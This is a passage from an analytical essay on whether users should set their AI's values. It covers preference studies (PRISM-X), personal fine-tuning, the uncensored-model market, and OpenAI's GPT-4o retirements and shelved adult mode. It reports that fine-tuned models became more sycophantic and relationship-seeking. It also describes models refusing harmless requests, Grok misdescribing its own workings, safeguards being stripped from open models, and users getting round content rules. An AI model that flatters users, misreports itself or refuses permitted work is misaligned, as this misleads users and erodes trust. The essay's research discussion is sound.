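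People who asked for truth often meant different things by it. Some wanted the AI to gather all sides of a question so they could make up their own minds. Others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts, and a smaller group wanted science or peer review. A few wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular, or asked the AI to reject political correctness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale doubt that a single model of human preferences can capture all of this.

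These figures are weaker evidence of conflict than they first appear. Participants wrote about 40 words each, so the percentages reflect what came to mind first, and the 51% who didn't mention truth were presumably not asking for lies. Sorting the answers also took judgement, and two human coders agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Many of the different meanings of truth are also compatible with each other. One well-sourced answer that sets out the main positions and admits uncertainty would satisfy most of these people, though probably not someone who regards the expert consensus as propaganda.

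Participants disagreed most clearly about how human an AI should seem and how strict its guardrails should be. About 15% mentioned human-likeness; of these, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. One person wanted an AI that would "validate why I may feel certain ways", while others found a sociable AI creepy or worried that it would replace human relationships. About 11% mentioned guardrails; of these, 65% were in favour and 23% against. No single setting can satisfy both sides of either dispute, but an adjustable one could, at least where the choice affects only the user.

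Only 12% asked for customization or adaptation, and 1% said they didn't want it. Many of the requests were for the AI to behave differently in different settings, such as work and storytelling. People also wrote rules with exceptions, such as that the AI should never be abusive unless the user expressly requests it. OpenAI's defaults have the same structure, which is hard to express by choosing between two answers.

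Another 18% objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users. Some complained of a "woke/liberal" slant and others of a white, male, Eurocentric one. Many of them wanted a neutral AI, which is different from wanting one that shares their politics. A user who distrusts the company's idea of neutrality may still want the power to correct it.

### Four models in a blind test

Wanting different things doesn't guarantee that a personal model will provide them. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, published in May 2026, tested this by inviting the original participants back. In September 2025, nearly two years after the first study, 530 of them returned. They had been born in 52 countries and lived in 32. Each compared four models without knowing which was which:

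- a generic model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters
- a model prompted with the participant's profile, containing either basic demographics or a fuller summary of their preferences and past conversations
- a model fine-tuned (trained further) on PRISM ratings in a way that adapted it to the participant's own
- a model fine-tuned on pooled feedback, meaning everyone's ratings combined

Participants sent one opening message to all four models and picked the best answer. They then talked to each model, for a total of at least two minutes. Afterwards, they ranked and rated the models and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription. They did this once for each of the three original kinds of conversation and for a new kind about emotional wellbeing.

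### How the personal model learned

The two fine-tuned models started from the same generic model and learned from the same ratings. The pooled model was trained with direct preference optimisation, which makes the answers people preferred more likely, and the ones they rejected less likely, than in the original model. The personal model was trained with an extension of this method that also accounts for who expressed each preference.

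Take a question *x*, an answer *y₁* that user *u* preferred, and an answer *y₂* that the same user rated lower. Write π(*y*|*x*,*u*) for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer for that user, and π₀(*y*|*x*) for the probability that the original model gives to it. The training first computes a margin:

m(u) = β × [log(π(y₁|x,u) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x,u) / π₀(y₂|x))]

The margin is positive when training has shifted the model towards the answer this user preferred. The constant β controls how far the model departs from the original. The training then minimises the average, over all the rated pairs, of:

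loss = −[α × log σ(m(u)) + (1 − α) × log σ(m(u₀))]

Here σ is a function that turns any margin into a number between 0 and 1, and *u₀* is a generic user about whom the system has no information. The weight α sets how much the named user counts in training relative to the generic one, from 0 (only the generic user) to 1 (only the named user). Kirk and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gave the two equal weight.

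Suppose a participant preferred a blunt answer. If the model favours that answer for this participant, with a margin of 2, but favours neither answer for the generic user, with a margin of 0, the loss is 0.5 × 0.13 + 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.41. Making the blunt answer more likely for the generic user would lower the loss further. But if most other participants dislike blunt answers, their ratings make such answers less likely for the generic user, and the model has to limit them to the participant who preferred them.

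The system stores what it learns about someone in ten "soft tokens", which work like ten invisible words in front of the question. It builds these by mixing ten components that all users share, in proportions it learns for each user. The only information specific to each user is therefore ten numbers. These are enough to place someone among a few common types, but probably not to record an unusual set of convictions.

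### A large gain from tuning and a small one from making it personal

Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the generic one, and they liked the prompted model least.

| Measure | Tuned to the individual | Tuned on pooled ratings | Prompted with a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer chosen as best (generic model: 22.0%) | 31.8% | 28.5% | 17.7% |
| Odds of being ranked first, relative to the generic model | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
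| Rating out of 100, relative to the generic model | +5.8 | +4.3 | −3.6 |
| Weekly payment offered, relative to the generic model | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | −$0.22 |

The individual model beat the pooled one by about 1.5 points out of 100. That gap was statistically significant, but the differences in first choices, final rankings and payments were not. Most of the benefit came from training on a varied group of people, and tuning to the individual added little.

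Response length explains much of the remaining difference. The fine-tuned models' first answers averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one, and each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the individual model remained slightly ahead in first choices, with 1.14 times the generic model's odds, compared with 1.02 times for the pooled model. In the final rankings, both had 1.19 times the generic model's odds, so individual tuning no longer had an advantage over pooled tuning.

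The adjustment also removed the prompted model's disadvantage in first choices and rankings, but only part of its disadvantage in ratings. Prompting's loss is therefore limited evidence about ChatGPT's custom instructions. Commercial assistants mostly personalize by adding text to the prompt, as this model did, but they use far more capable models and better prompts. The experiment does show that fine-tuning can take little compute to run, because ten soft tokens did better than profiles of 175 or 581 tokens.

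### Flattery that nobody set

Fine-tuning also changed how the models talked. Kirk and colleagues had another AI score the conversations from 1 to 10. Compared with the other two models, the fine-tuned ones scored 0.50 higher on sycophancy and 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking, which means acting as a friend and claiming shared experiences. They were also more specific and slightly less willing to take a position. The shifts were modest, and the individual model's average sycophancy score was only about 3 out of 10.

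With length held constant, participants' ratings rose by 2.25 points for each extra point of sycophancy, 1.11 for each point of relationship-seeking, and 4.88 for each point of specificity, so people weren't only responding to flattery. When a model flattered more, the user tended to agree with it more, and the model then tended to flatter more in return. We can't tell from ratings given within the hour whether this is good for anyone, and trials of sycophantic personal advice give some reason for concern.

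A model trained on someone's ratings may not carry out that person's wishes, because a user who wants accuracy may still reward a mistake they don't notice. In their constitutions, people asked for truth more than anything else, and many objected to being influenced. Yet when Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the original conversations, they found two in which the user had picked the answer with the most factual mistakes.

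Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what PRISM participants had called important with what they later rewarded. Features the survey never asked about, including length, formatting and the language of refusals, predicted ratings at least as well as textual measures of the qualities it did ask about. People's general priorities predicted little about how they would treat these features. Concrete requests were better predictors, and people who asked for shorter answers in one conversation gave length less weight in others.

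If a person's stated wishes conflict with their ratings, an advocate of user sovereignty should usually side with the stated wishes. A person who writes "don't flatter me" has made a decision about their AI, whereas one who rates a flattering answer 80 out of 100 has reacted to that answer and may not know that the score will act as an instruction to the model.

### Users would rather be asked

PRISM-X participants also rated six ways of personalizing an AI on usefulness, comfort and how much control each would leave them. Methods that rely on the user's explicit input averaged 74 out of 100, compared with 52 for methods that infer preferences without it. Written instructions scored highest, at about 76, followed by ratings of answers at 73. Full chat history scored about 64, demographics 61 and psychological characteristics 50. Tracking people's faces or eye movements with a camera scored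 lowest, at 36.

Chat history scored only about 6 points below written instructions on usefulness but 15 points below on control. People could see the use of an AI that remembers them but felt they had less say over it. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) reports similar reactions from 20 people to ChatGPT's memory in software work. They liked personalization when it saved them effort, but they worried about privacy and preferred a memory limited to the project over one about them personally. OpenAI's guidance on using memory silently fits poorly with these preferences.

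Participants took the survey after spending most of an hour rating answers, which may have made ratings seem more natural to them. Rating also gives users less control than it seems to, because they choose the score but don't choose or see what the model learns from it. A method that people approved of could therefore produce sycophancy they had never requested. Written instructions are full customization, while training on ratings is closer to inference from evidence that the user knowingly supplies.

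Inferring what users want also works rather badly, at least with the older model that Kirk and colleagues tried, so companies should probably ask users even when they think they already know. The researchers gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, constitution and description of their own values, and asked it to rank the same four conversations. It picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings matched their first choice 69% of the time.

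### Do the small gains weaken the case for individual control?

On a straightforward reading, individual control can add little if a model trained on everyone's feedback pleases people almost as much as one trained on their own. Other evidence supports this. When Chen and colleagues tried to predict which answers PRISM participants would choose, information about the person improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group improved it by 1.11. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports an experiment over several sessions in which neither a survey nor a memory of past chats made a chatbot seem more competent or its answers more appropriate.

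But the method may have missed deeper differences. The personal model learned from about six conversations' worth of ratings per person, all two years old, and stored what it learned in ten numbers. Chen and colleagues did find stable differences in what individuals rewarded, especially in how much they valued length, but the histories were too short to estimate them well. The pooled model may also have been somewhat personal already. It could learn what people who ask about religion tend to like, for example, and returning participants may have raised the same subjects again.

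The models in both PRISM and PRISM-X were told to keep their answers to about 50 words, which left little room for differences in values to appear. A Catholic and an atheist could both approve of 50 careful words on abortion but might disagree about an hour of advice on a pregnancy. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that the usual ways of collecting preferences cannot learn some preferences at all. One obvious reason is that people can't reward an answer that no model has given them.

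Averages can also hide effects on a minority. In the original study, Kirk and colleagues simulated letting small groups choose one model for everybody. In the American sample, a group of 100 white participants chose models that did well for the population as a whole but left non-white participants worse off. Individual tuning could similarly do almost nothing for most people and a great deal for a few whose wishes are far from the average. Those few have the most to gain from user sovereignty, because a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences will tend to fit the majority's wishes better than theirs.

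Both readings are partly right. The results are fairly good evidence that training a separate model for each user, by this method and with this little data, will not make most users noticeably happier. They are much weaker evidence about deep moral disagreement, which short answers and quick ratings detect poorly. The studies did find differences over length, warmth and guardrails, most of which a user could describe in a sentence. That favours a good shared default with clear settings, which is roughly what OpenAI offers, over a system that tries to learn each person's values by watching them.

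### Satisfaction and the right to decide

Even if the individual model had won by 30 points, that would have shown only that people like models tuned to them, not that they have the right to set those models' values. Someone might be happier in clothes picked by a sister with better taste, but the sister would still have no right to decide what they wear.

By the same reasoning, the actual PRISM-X result does not undermine user sovereignty. If pleasing people were enough to confer authority, the researchers who trained the pooled model would have had almost as good a claim to set everyone's values as the users themselves. A company could make a similar claim by polling a large and varied group, training a model on the results and showing that its customers were satisfied. Advocates who defend user sovereignty on the grounds of satisfaction will have little basis for objecting when the company's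 model scores higher.

An AI also partly shapes users' satisfaction with it, since flattery raises the score. In the original PRISM paper, Kirk and colleagues raised a related worry about whether there are limits to "legitimate" human feedback. People may want things that are bad for themselves, because they are short-sighted or lack information, or things that are bad for others. Mill's harm principle treats these cases differently, but a satisfaction score can't separate them because it records only how much the user liked the answer.

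If users have the right, the small gains affect how much a company should spend on respecting it. Training a separate model for every customer would be expensive and, on this evidence, would do little for most of them. Letting customers write their own instructions and see what the system has inferred about them would cost far less and give them more control.

PRISM-X didn't give participants that control. The researchers inserted participants' constitutions into one version of the prompted model, but nobody could edit the instructions or correct what a model had learned. This made the blind comparison fair, but the study tested personalization rather than customization. A direct test of user sovereignty would let people set their own AI's values and revise them over several months. The researchers could then offer to replace those settings with someone else's higher-scoring ones and see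 how many people accepted.

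## Demand for uncensored models

PRISM participants could choose only among the answers researchers showed them. Outside such studies, some people avoid AI companies' limits by using uncensored models, which have been altered or trained so that they seldom refuse requests. Users can make one by removing the safeguards from an open-weight model. Thousands of uncensored models are free to download, and several companies sell access to them. This market may seem to show that users reject the values AI companies build in, which would support user sovereignty.

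### What the advocates say

In *Uncensored Models* (2023), Eric Hartford gives four reasons for making such models. One is that American popular culture isn't the only culture, so Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims all "deserve their model". Another is that refusals obstruct legitimate uses, such as writing a novel with a torturer in it or satisfying curiosity about how a bomb works. Hartford also appeals to ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He compares the model to his toaster, which toasts when he wants, and sees no reason for a model on his own machine to argue with him. Finally, he argues that a group that wants to build its own values into a model needs to start with one that doesn't have somebody else's.

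This last reason treats the uncensored model as a starting point. A religious school, for example, could take one and add its own rules. But it is hard to produce a model with no values. Hartford wanted to remove biased answers as well as refusals. A reader commenting on the essay asked how he would recognise bias, and whether he would just be substituting his own. Refusals are easy to spot, but calling an answer biased requires a view about what an unbiased answer would be.

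Hartford thinks OpenAI's choices are "pretty good" for general purposes and that popular public chatbots should resist dangerous questions. But he argues that alternatives should exist, which is closer to Nozick's framework than to a demand that every AI obey its user.

The startup Nous Research comes closer to full user sovereignty. When it released Hermes 3 in August 2024, it complained that closed models "hallucinate an authority's form of morality" and promised AIs that "seamlessly align to individuals and their needs and wants". Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) wrote in *Hermes 3 Technical Report* that for their model there is "no such thing as latent thoughtcrime", and they trained it to follow instructions exactly. In August 2025, the company described its successor, Hermes 4, as both "user-aligned" and "neutrally aligned". But a user-aligned model is not always neutral, since one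 that helps a landlord write a threatening letter to a tenant is helping one side against the other.

Erik Voorhees, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange ShapeShift, launched Venice.ai in May 2024. Axios (2024) reported that the service promised not to store questions or censor answers, and that Voorhees likened its purpose to the separation of church and state. In an interview with Chris (2025) for BitCourier, he argued that people who reject monopolies over religion, speech and money should also reject one over intelligence. His colleague Baker-Taylor (2024) argued in *The Future of AI* that private companies have no more right than governments to monopolise truth. The Advocates, a libertarian group, place Venice in the tradition of those who won free speech from "kings and inquisitions".

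The comparison with the church supports having many AIs with different values, but it doesn't show that any of them should be without rules. A country with twenty churches has no religious monopoly, even if all of them are strict.

Abliteration, the newest of these companies, was founded in Palo Alto in 2025 and advertises AI that "doesn't say no". Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that it released its latest model at the end of August 2026, built on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Abliteration offers the model for security testing that other models decline to do. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "alarming" that American companies can sell dangerous capabilities without regulation.

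Even Abliteration's models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. VentureBeat found that Nous's chatbot balked at a request about making methamphetamine, though Nous described this as "common sense warnings rather than hard-stop rails". So these companies also set limits, though far looser ones, and like OpenAI, they have to justify them. Abliteration's rule on self-harm restricts adults largely for their own good, which Mill's principle doesn't allow.

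### How many there are

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, September 2026) gives the most recent detailed count. It covers models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The survey found 3,471 original uncensored models, whose makers had deliberately weakened the trained tendency to refuse requests, and 8,164 compressed copies, which run more easily on ordinary computers. Makers published about 89 originals a month until November 2025 and about 338 a month after that, as the work became easier.

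*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a much larger earlier count of 11,598 uncensored models on the same site as of July 2025. Excluding compressed versions leaves about 2,950. The paper's definition is also wider, covering any model without proper safeguards, including those whose makers never added any.

This definition greatly affects the download figures. The 11,598 models had an average of 15,461 downloads each, about 179 million in all. The ten most popular accounted for about 85 million of these, and without them the average drops to about 8,100. Only 8% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads, so the typical model had far fewer than the average. Several of the top ten are also general-purpose models, such as Mistral 7B and the much older GPT-Neo, which researchers and programmers have used for all sorts of ordinary work. Their downloads are almost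 no evidence of how many people wanted a model that would not refuse.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched models' names and descriptions for terms such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered", which should come closer to measuring deliberate demand. By September 2025 he had found 8,608 models with a total of 43.1 million recorded downloads, while one ordinary model from the Chinese company Alibaba had 38.4 million. Even the 43.1 million figure may be too high, because his search terms included "roleplay", and a model can play a role without having lost its safeguards.

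"Uncensored" is a matter of degree, and partly a marketing term, because these models still refuse some requests. Sokhansanj tested 20 of them on 50 unsafe prompts, and they complied with 80% on average, compared with 19% for unmodified models. VentureBeat reports that Hermes 4 scored 57% on Nous's own test of how often models answer questions that others refuse, compared with about 17% for one of Anthropic's models.

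Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that use or recommend an uncensored model. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were security tools and 16% processed documents. A separate classification by intent labelled 25% explicitly malicious and 75% ambiguous, meaning they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. There was no category for harmless applications, so a program that summarises contracts would presumably count as ambiguous. An AI model did the sorting in a single pass, and Garcia and colleagues did not have people check its work.

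### Why people want them

Uncensored models run on users' own computers and don't need the internet, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), so nobody can directly observe how most people use them. The evidence about motives comes from what makers advertise, what applications do and what users write in public.

**Needless refusals** are the motive that most directly concerns a company's values. Wright reports that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. Chen and colleagues also found that the wording of refusals was among the features that predicted which responses PRISM participants rated highly. A rule that is right on average will still fail some people who have a good reason for asking, and they usually can't prove it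 to a chatbot. Wright thinks removing the safeguards altogether would be reckless. A company could instead make its refusals more accurate.

Security work provides the best evidence that refusals can harm people other than the user. Andrew Ng's *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) describes a serious cyberattack that users of one closed model had accidentally set off. Guardrails kept other closed models from helping with the defence, so the defenders used an open-weight model instead. One incident can't settle whether open models help attackers or defenders more, and an open-weight model isn't necessarily uncensored. But the defenders' complaint was that they couldn't do work most people would have wanted to succeed, not that somebody had imposed a morality on them.

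**Fiction and sex** account for much of what makers advertise. About 30% of the models that Lin and colleagues identified mentioned sexual role-play in their descriptions or tags, while fewer than 4% mentioned offensive security and a similar share mentioned medical advice. Of 52 commercial web applications that used such models, 37 offered sexual role-play. This is partly because two of the seven directories the researchers searched specialised in sexual chatbots. Garcia and colleagues classed only about 6% of the applications they found on GitHub as sexual role-play or storytelling. Mill's principle would protect most of this material, though not all of it, if adults made it up and read it in private. Lin and colleagues describe one paid service with over 14,000 active users, some of whom wrote prompts to get around its rules against child sexual abuse material.

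People who want privacy have a reason to use an open-weight model, but little reason to want an uncensored one. The civic charity mySociety says in *Running open LLM models* (2025) that such models let it work with private data without sharing it with outside companies. It uses an adapted version of Meta's Llama to flag letters about immigration on its freedom-of-information website. Venice sells privacy and uncensored models together, but others are beginning to offer privacy alone. Miller notes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) that OpenAI said in November it was testing a service in which only checked code on protected hardware can read a user's prompt. If such services become standard, some of Venice's customers may realize that they wanted privacy and did not care about refusals.

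**Political distrust** is prominent in advocates' writing, but its importance to ordinary users is harder to establish. One developer of software for removing safeguards told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, which creates a "stifling intellectual climate". The second most "liked" model in Lin and colleagues' data was a version of China's DeepSeek R1 that the American company Perplexity had altered to answer questions about subjects Beijing censors. This is probably the most sympathetic example in the market, because the restrictions came from a government that its citizens can't vote out. In PRISM, many people who complained about political slant wanted a neutral AI, and removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily make it neutral.

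Some people want uncensored models for **crime**. On one cybercrime forum, someone who wanted an AI for scam calls was recommended software that removes safeguards. In a chat room sympathetic to Islamic State, someone claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack with explosives. The share of use that is criminal is much less certain. Two security professionals who reviewed 229 GitHub applications for Lin and colleagues judged only 14 malicious, or 6%, all of them for sexual role-play or storytelling. Garcia and colleagues used an AI classifier on a later and larger set and reported 25%. The two studies used different definitions, so the true share could lie between these figures or outside them. Nor do these percentages measure harm, since one successful attack could matter more than a thousand ordinary chatbots.

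### What Grok's paying users complained about

Most people who dislike a chatbot's limits grumble, cancel or complain rather than download another model. For *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, Novak (2026) used a freedom-of-information request to obtain consumer complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The agency had 873 complaints that mentioned Grok and released 153 of them. Novak couldn't verify them individually because the agency had removed identifying details.

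Many complaints were about subscriptions people couldn't cancel or xAI's cuts to how much they could generate, rather than about values, and the phrase "bait and switch" kept appearing. A few people did want content restrictions removed. One Texan asked for "everything completely uncensored", including explicit deepfakes, which raises the separate problem of sexual images of real people.

Other complaints about moderation were as much about consistency as about strictness. A subscriber in Minnesota reported that Grok had suddenly blocked prompts and images that had worked for weeks. A writer in New Jersey had used it for fiction without trouble since December, but then it began to lecture about morality and refuse scenes where a character steals a college fund or plans a kidnapping. Both customers had paid for a product that later became more restrictive. Clear notice and a refund might have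 satisfied them without any change to Grok's values.

A South Carolina customer complained that Grok ignored the custom instructions that xAI invites users to write. The main evidence was Grok's own output saying that it did, which is weak evidence because chatbots often misdescribe how they work. If the complaint is accurate, the problem is more serious for user sovereignty than a refusal to write about kidnapping, because the user's stated choices had no effect.

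Some people wanted Grok to be more restrained. Some complained of racial bias, and one user alleged that Grok had produced disturbing, unrequested images, including one of a child being harmed and others of the user without clothes. Complaints are a poor guide to how common these problems are, because satisfied customers don't complain to regulators. But they do show that Grok's customers disagree about whether its limits should be tighter or looser.

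### What the demand can show

Economists use the term revealed preference for the idea that people's choices show what they want, often more reliably than their words do. A revealed-preference argument about uncensored models would rest on two problematic inferences, first that people who choose them must reject the values of censored models, and then that companies therefore have no right to impose those values.

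Download counts are an imprecise measure of how many people use uncensored models. Sokhansanj notes that Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, and that someone who runs a model on a new computer or cloud server may download it again, so one person can account for several downloads. Downloads can also understate use, because a single download can supply a service with thousands of customers. That was probably rare for uncensored models in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models.

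The people who seek these models out are also unusual. Someone who is satisfied with ChatGPT has no reason to look for a replacement that never refuses. In the PRISM constitutions, whose writers didn't have to seek out an uncensored model to take part, people who mentioned guardrails favoured them by almost three to one. Market demand is evidence that a minority strongly wants uncensored models, but we can't use it to estimate the size of that minority.

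Even a deliberate choice of an uncensored model can be hard to interpret, because the model may also be free, private and usable offline. A novelist who wants help writing a murder has to accept a model that will also help with a real murder, since nobody sells a version that relaxes only the rule blocking her. Her download would look like a preference for no limits, even if she wanted only one changed. Better customization in mainstream products would probably reduce this demand, and the size of the drop would be a fairly good measure of how much of it came from people who wanted specific limits changed rather than all of them removed.

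Even if a perfect count showed that millions of people wanted AIs without any bounds, it wouldn't show that they had a right to them. The same is true of the satisfaction scores in PRISM-X. There is steady demand for stolen phones, for example, but that doesn't give anyone a right to buy them. An advocate who relies on growing demand would also have to accept that the right shrinks when demand falls.

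More modestly, demand is evidence that the companies' bounds have real drawbacks for some users, so a company can't defend them by claiming that nobody minds. The supply of uncensored models also matters, because on Steingrüber and Baum's account a refusal is coercive only if the user has no reasonable alternative. The International AI Safety Report, as Michigan Public summarises it, puts open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, says that a $400 laptop is now enough to alter one. For people with the skill to use them, these models therefore weaken the charge that OpenAI or Anthropic is coercing anybody by refusing, so the critics who supply them have done a lot to make the companies' bounds legitimate.

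### Owning the model

The advocates can reply, without relying on demand, that a user's settings are only permissions as long as a company runs the model, because the company can change the rules, read the conversation or retire the model. Nobody else can do those things to a copy on the user's own computer, so on this argument, owning the model is the only full form of user control.

This is a strong argument about security. The case for user sovereignty requires a choice that nobody can take away at will, and a model stored on the user's own disk meets that condition better than any promise in OpenAI's Model Spec. The argument also explains why someone might reasonably want an open-weight model even if ChatGPT would refuse none of their requests.

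This demand is weaker as an argument about values, because removing refusals leaves most of a model's values unchanged. Abliteration is advertised as removing refusals while "everything else is left alone". That is meant to reassure users about the model's abilities, but it would apply equally to the model's assumptions about families or its habits when discussing politics. Garcia and colleagues traced 38% of uncensored models to Chinese originals and 57% to Western ones, mostly from Meta, Google and Mistral. Someone who downloads one of these gets a model with values that a large company chose and refusals that a stranger removed. To set the values themselves, users would have to train the model further, and few will do that.

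Hartford's toaster analogy also supports less than he wants it to. Car owners may drive where they like, but they need a licence and must obey speed limits. Hartford accepts part of this, since he tells readers that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output, as they would be with a knife. This is a respectable liberal position, in which the law punishes harm after the fact and does not restrict the tool. It works fairly well for knives because one knife can do only limited damage and the police can often find out who used it. It would work much less well for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

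Mill's rules for selling poison offer a middle course, with a label on the bottle and a register of buyers. Hugging Face can label models, and Lin and colleagues found its "Not-For-All-Audience" notice on 17% of the models they identified. A register is much harder to keep because anyone who has a model can copy it for free. Garcia and colleagues report that after one large account disappeared from Hugging Face, copies of its models persisted elsewhere. Nobody can take these copies back, which makes ownership secure for dishonest users as well as honest ones.

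Many people who want an uncensored model use a service such as Venice because they lack a suitable computer or don't want the bother of running a model themselves. Venice sells access to 144 models, including mainstream ones from OpenAI and Anthropic and an uncensored one that it commissioned from Hartford. Its customers face fewer restrictions, but they don't own the models, and the company can change its catalogue and terms.

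## GPT-4o, adult mode and choices a company can withdraw

Most people use AI that runs on a company's servers, so the company can change or remove what they have chosen. OpenAI twice took GPT-4o away from people who preferred it, and it promised adults fewer restrictions but then shelved the plan. The case for user sovereignty requires a choice that nobody can take away at will, and both episodes give good reason to doubt that ChatGPT's users have one.

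### The two removals of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it remained ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Many users liked its warm manner, but it could be too agreeable, and in April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had made it flatter people. On 7 August 2025, the company launched GPT-5, made it the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested within hours, according to Lai (2026) in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pledged "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, as reported in TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

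Users who regained access to GPT-4o didn't always get it when they selected it. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had picked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat. People who had chosen GPT-4o for comfort could therefore lose it when they most wanted it, though OpenAI may well have been right to want a more careful model for someone in distress.

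On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, that could mean hundreds of thousands of people. The figure also understates demand if OpenAI counted free users in the total, because those users couldn't select GPT-4o.

Two studies of posts under the hashtag #keep4o describe what the protesters wanted. Lai collected 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it, often for work. One creative professional said that losing it without notice was a huge blow to their business. Others objected to the loss of choice, including a user who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Rights came up in 52% of the posts that used words such as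 "forced" and about 15% of the rest. However, only 31 posts used such words, and people who wrote "forced" were probably already thinking about rights.

Wu's larger study covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain and take responsibility for its decisions, and 42% called for GPT-4o to be kept or restored. About 20% called for users to have more control over which model they used, and 12% for fair notice or an adequate replacement. Fewer than 4% called for long-term preservation or independent use, for example by releasing the model's weights, and 1% for compensation or other redress. These figures are approximate, because an AI model sorted the posts and Wu has not yet checked how it classified demands against human judgement. They also cover only people who cared enough to use the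 hashtag.

### Adult mode

Altman announced adult mode in October 2025, writing that OpenAI would "treat adult users like adults" and allow them sexually explicit conversations. OpenAI planned to launch it in December, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, as Android Authority reported in *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026). A spokesperson said the company still believed in treating adults like adults but had work that mattered to more users, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely.

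The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times, gives several reasons for the decision. When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest that were hard to filter out. Advisers warned that users could form unhealthy attachments, and one feared a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Some employees doubted that the project fitted the company's mission, and some investors thought it would make too little profit to justify the risk to the company's reputation. OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages also made mistakes about 10% of the time, so some children would have gained access.

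OpenAI said it would research the long-term effects of explicit chats before deciding what to do. In September 2026, adult mode still had no launch date and the existing restrictions remained in place, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article on the Brazilian news site Crítica.

These were mostly sensible reasons to wait. A company need not release everything it announces, and nobody lost anything they already had. But staff, advisers and investors all influenced the decision, while adult users, whom OpenAI had promised to treat like adults, had no formal part in it. OpenAI could shelve the product and keep affirming the principle because the principle had never entitled users to anything.

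### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit developed the objection that best fits these episodes in *Republicanism* (1997), named after a tradition of political thought that goes back to ancient Rome. On a common liberal view, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them. Pettit's counterexample is a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes. The slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he wanted. Flattering the master to stay in favour may make the slave's life more comfortable, but it doesn't make him any freer.

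The slave lacks what Pettit calls non-domination, which means not being subject to another's unchecked power, even power that is never used. Power is unchecked when its holder can use it without having to answer to the people it affects. The kindly master therefore dominates the slave even if he never interferes with him. A law can interfere with citizens without dominating them if they jointly control it.

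OpenAI lets ChatGPT users choose a model and a tone, but it can withdraw either without their agreement, and they have no vote on the decision and no independent body to appeal to. The choice is therefore a permission that lasts only as long as OpenAI is willing to offer it. A sovereign's authority doesn't depend on the goodwill of those it is supposed to direct, so a user with a wide choice of settings is still not sovereign. This would be true even if OpenAI had never retired a model. The same applies to the powers that OpenAI's Model Spec delegates to users.

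The comparison between a software subscriber and a slave is about the structure of the power over them, not its severity. A master controls nearly everything a slave does, while OpenAI controls one service that people can stop using. Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree. A bakery that stops making someone's favourite loaf hardly dominates them, since they can buy another loaf and the baker has no other power over them. A person who asks ChatGPT for recipes is in much the same position. Someone who has built a business around one model, or who depends on it in a crisis, has much more to lose from OpenAI's decisions.

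Pettit's argument does not refute the claim that users ought to set their AI's values, because people can have a right to something that others are able to take from them. A tenant, for example, has a right to a flat even if a lawless landlord could seize it. The argument does undermine the further claim that a company has given users this authority by adding a settings page. An advocate of user sovereignty can accept this and ask for stronger protections than OpenAI offers.

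### Leaving and complaining

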